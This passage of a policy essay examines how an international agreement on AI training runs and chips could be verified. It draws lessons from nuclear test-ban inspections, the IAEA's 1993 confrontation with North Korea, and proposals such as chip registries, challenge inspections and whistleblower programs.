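In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) wrote that the United States had cut its demand from 12 to 20 inspections a year to eight to ten, and had hoped the Soviet Union would make a similar move from its offer of two or three. Khrushchev believed that an American negotiator had already offered to accept two to four. The negotiator denied it, and according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, no interpreter had been present. Kennedy's own advisers disagreed about how many inspections were necessary.

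By early 1963 the two sides had moved closer, with the Soviet Union offering three inspections a year and the United States asking for seven. They still failed to agree, and on July 15 Khrushchev told the American envoy that he would allow no inspections. The treaty signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but it didn't cover underground tests, the only kind for which verifying a ban would have required inspectors.

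To compare the two numbers, suppose 100 tremors a year were unexplained and ten of them were secret tests. Three randomly chosen inspections would have a 27 percent chance of reaching at least one test site, and seven would have a 53 percent chance. Inspectors could do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, such as those in areas without earthquakes. But seismology cannot establish whether a 27 percent risk of exposure would deter a government, or whether the extra 26 percentage points are worth four more visits by inspectors who might be spies.

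Daley (2026) applies this history to AI in *Proving the Negative*, an article for the national security site War on the Rocks. Daley, the chief AI officer of a Canadian university, considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. He expects the two governments' worries to reinforce each other. Fear of espionage would lead a state to restrict what monitors see. The restrictions would leave doubt about compliance, which opponents of the agreement would use to demand stricter checks, and those checks would increase the fear of espionage. Better analysis software could make this worse because it would also extract more secrets from the same data.

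In the test-ban debate, opponents pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion in a large underground cavity. This was physically possible but hard, and opponents tended to assume the most favorable conditions for the cheater. In a debate over AI, opponents could raise a similar objection about a training run split among dozens of small sites. To make such arguments easier to settle, Daley proposes that the parties test evasion methods together before negotiating positions harden, and that a jointly trusted panel publish the results with their uncertainty while keeping the methods secret. The international group of scientists who developed much of the later test-ban monitoring system is a precedent, but their work took two decades.

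Daley's cycle is plausible but untested, and it concerns declared training runs more than hidden chips. For hidden chips, the pressure would probably be greatest over inspections of military sites.

### Who should judge

Rival governments have the best intelligence, but they also have the strongest reasons to read it selectively. The Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations all reported excellent Soviet compliance with the SALT agreements. According to SIPRI's book, the Reagan administration rejected that conclusion using the same evidence.

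An international inspectorate has less to gain from a particular answer than a government does, but it depends on states for access and much of its information. Giving every state an equal right to verify doesn't solve this, because some states lack the means to use it. A 1971 treaty against placing nuclear weapons on the seabed lets any party observe suspicious activity, but for many years only the two superpowers had the equipment to do so. Independent researchers can publish everything they find and let others check it, which governments and inspectors usually can't. But they can't enter a building without permission, and nobody has to answer their questions.

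It makes sense for inspectors to report the facts and a probability, for outside researchers to check whatever is public, and for governments to then decide what to do. An inspectorate has no special knowledge of how much harm a war or a missed breach would do. Daley adds that the parties should agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what follows from one, because they are unlikely to agree once one of them is accused.

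### The special inspection that North Korea refused

The IAEA faced this decision in 1993, after its samples had contradicted North Korea's account of its plutonium. It first tried milder steps than a special inspection, which is a visit outside the routine schedule, if necessary to a place the state has not declared. It asked for an informal visit by officials, which it thought North Korea would find more acceptable. A special inspection of an undeclared site was "a measure never before taken". A mission to Pyongyang in January achieved nothing.

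On February 9 the agency's director general, Hans Blix, formally requested access to two suspected waste sites. North Korea offered to keep discussing the inconsistencies but refused access, according to the United Nations copy of the agency's report. In an interview published by PNNL, an American government laboratory, a former inspector recalls that satellite images persuaded the agency's board to back the request by showing a waste area that had later been covered with earth, grass and trees.

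North Korea announced on March 12 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On April 1 the board found it in breach of its inspection agreement. The board did not have to decide how much plutonium North Korea was hiding, because refusing the inspection was itself a breach, and nobody disputed the refusal.

The finding did not produce access. North Korea suspended its withdrawal on June 11, a day before it would have taken effect, then claimed a "unique" status under the treaty and allowed only limited inspections. In May 1994 it was unloading fuel from its reactor so fast that inspectors were about to lose the chance to set aside rods that could reveal the reactor's history. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported Blix's warning that the agency would then be unable to verify how much plutonium North Korea had produced. Former president Jimmy Carter's visit to Pyongyang opened the way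 to the Agreed Framework, which left the question of past plutonium production unresolved. North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

Olli Heinonen, who once headed the IAEA's inspections, counts only one other attempt at a special inspection. In 1992 Romania's new government asked the agency to investigate experiments conducted under the dictator it had overthrown, and the agency reported its results within about four months. Of the two attempts, only the one the state requested succeeded. A monitor should expect a guilty state to refuse an inspection, so the agreement needs to set out the consequences of refusing.

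### Publishing evidence and answering a charge

A government that publicly accuses another has to persuade people who cannot see its secrets. It can often do so by collecting the same evidence from an open source. If an informant describes new cooling equipment behind a hall, the government can buy a commercial satellite image and publish that instead. A careful reader may still infer from the choice of hall and date that the government had a tip, so it is safer to release images of several sites or wait until more people could have known about the equipment.

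When the main evidence has to stay secret, a monitor could publish two probabilities that the claim is true, such as 30 percent based on public evidence and 70 percent based on all the evidence. Readers would then know how much they were taking on trust. Some secrecy also deters cheating, because a state that doesn't know what others can detect must be more careful. SIPRI's book says this too, but argues that governments had kept far too much secret, leaving the public with little more than leaks and guesswork.

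An accused state cannot prove that it has no hidden chips anywhere, but it can answer a specific charge. If the claim is that 50,000 H100-equivalents were in a particular hall on June 1, the state can open the hall, hand over meter readings and show where chips with the listed serial numbers are now. It should therefore be entitled to know the place, date and quantity alleged, to hear beforehand what evidence would clear it, and to have time to reply. If the charge fails, the accuser should withdraw it as publicly as it was made.

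States can also have innocent reasons to refuse an inspection. Harack and colleagues note that Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors partly because he feared they would reveal how his security services protected him. Suppose 90 percent of guilty states and 45 percent of innocent ones would keep foreigners out of a military base. A refusal would then raise an estimated 30 percent chance of guilt to only 46 percent. It is better to treat refusal as a separate offense, as the IAEA's board did, than as proof of the original charge.

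Harack and colleagues also describe how a state can prepare to answer accusations without giving up secrets at the start. The state lists its sensitive sites and gives the monitor a digital code calculated from the list. The code does not reveal the sites, but it would no longer match if the state changed the list. If someone accuses the state over one site, the state can reveal that entry and prove that the site was on the list from the beginning. This method cannot show that the list was complete.

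### Terms that would make later claims easier to judge

| Term | How it would help | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline declaration of chips and sites | A monitor needs to find only one discrepancy, without having to prove what the chips were for | States may leave out old chips from the start |
| Chip registry with serial numbers and owners | Investigators could trace a chip found in the wrong place to its last declared owner | It depends on honest reports of sales, repairs and scrapping |
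| Location checks | A missing chip would come to light within days | Armed forces will not want rivals to know where their chips are |
| Challenge inspections at short notice | An accused state would have less time to move servers | States may refuse, or use the visits to spy |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Staff could report sites that nobody else knows about | A state can choose loyal staff or threaten their families |

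Baker and colleagues point out that a cap on how many chips a state may own is simpler to verify than a rule about how it uses them, because the monitor can ignore what the chips are doing. An agreement can also include terms that make outside surveillance easier. For example, the START nuclear treaty required both sides to broadcast data from missile tests unencrypted, and the Open Skies Treaty legalized unarmed surveillance flights.

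Harack and colleagues suggest what they call a highly speculative compromise for location checks. Both sides would inspect and seal a shipping container full of chips, which its owner could then move anywhere. Sensors would keep reporting that the seal was intact without revealing the location, and a container that lost contact for too long would have to come back for inspection.

The Chemical Weapons Convention already allows challenge inspections. Its executive council can block a request only by a three-quarters vote, so an accused state needs many allies to stop an inspection. Governments have been very reluctant to use the procedure.

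Baker and colleagues think that, of these measures, whistleblower programs are the most ready for use because they need no new technology. Harack and colleagues are more doubtful, and expect such programs to help in open fields such as academic research but not against secret government projects. They consider a scheme in which selected staff regularly visit a neutral site and answer in private whether they know of a violation, with only combined results reported. A government could still keep its secret project away from everyone selected.

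As of early December 2026, all of these terms were only proposals for AI chips. The nearest measures in force were American export rules. The United States and China could use their new channel for AI incidents to request clarification, but it gave neither side a right to inspect.

### Is political will the main obstacle?

A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose team drafted the strictest of the proposed agreements, argues that verification is "more blocked on political will rather than physical impossibility". If leaders believed that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, they would accept auditors inside AI companies and spend billions of dollars on better monitoring. The researcher expects monitors to find the vast majority of existing chips and nearly all new ones. Monitors could also watch the researchers who are critical to progress at the frontier,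 of whom there are perhaps 500, though that number is a guess. Watching them will help less as AI does more of the research.

Skeptics reply that political will and verification cannot be fully separated. States took decades to agree to ban chemical weapons, partly because they were waiting for a way to verify the ban. Daley adds that a government expecting a lasting advantage from winning the AI race has little reason to accept any monitoring. One reader of the institute's argument asked what would stop a drug cartel from buying leftover chips and hiring researchers. The institute answered that lawful demand would absorb most chips and that governments would crack down on smuggling, as they do with materials for weapons of mass destruction.

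A more serious difficulty is how the institute expects leaders to enforce the agreement. It imagines them threatening to destroy a suspect state's AI infrastructure unless the state can prove, "to a level I find sufficient", that dangerous work has stopped. No state can fully meet that demand, for the same reason that the Soviet Union could not prove it was hiding nothing.

The threshold formula can justify force on very weak evidence if it treats a hidden stock of chips as a catastrophe in itself. If the harm from a missed breach is set at 1,000,000 on the earlier scale, force becomes justified at a probability of about 0.09 percent, a threshold that almost any rumor would meet. If the chips instead had a one in 1,000 chance of leading to a catastrophe of that size, the expected harm from missing them would be 1,000, and the threshold for force would be 47 percent. A government considering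 a strike would therefore need to estimate what the chips could do as well as whether they exist.
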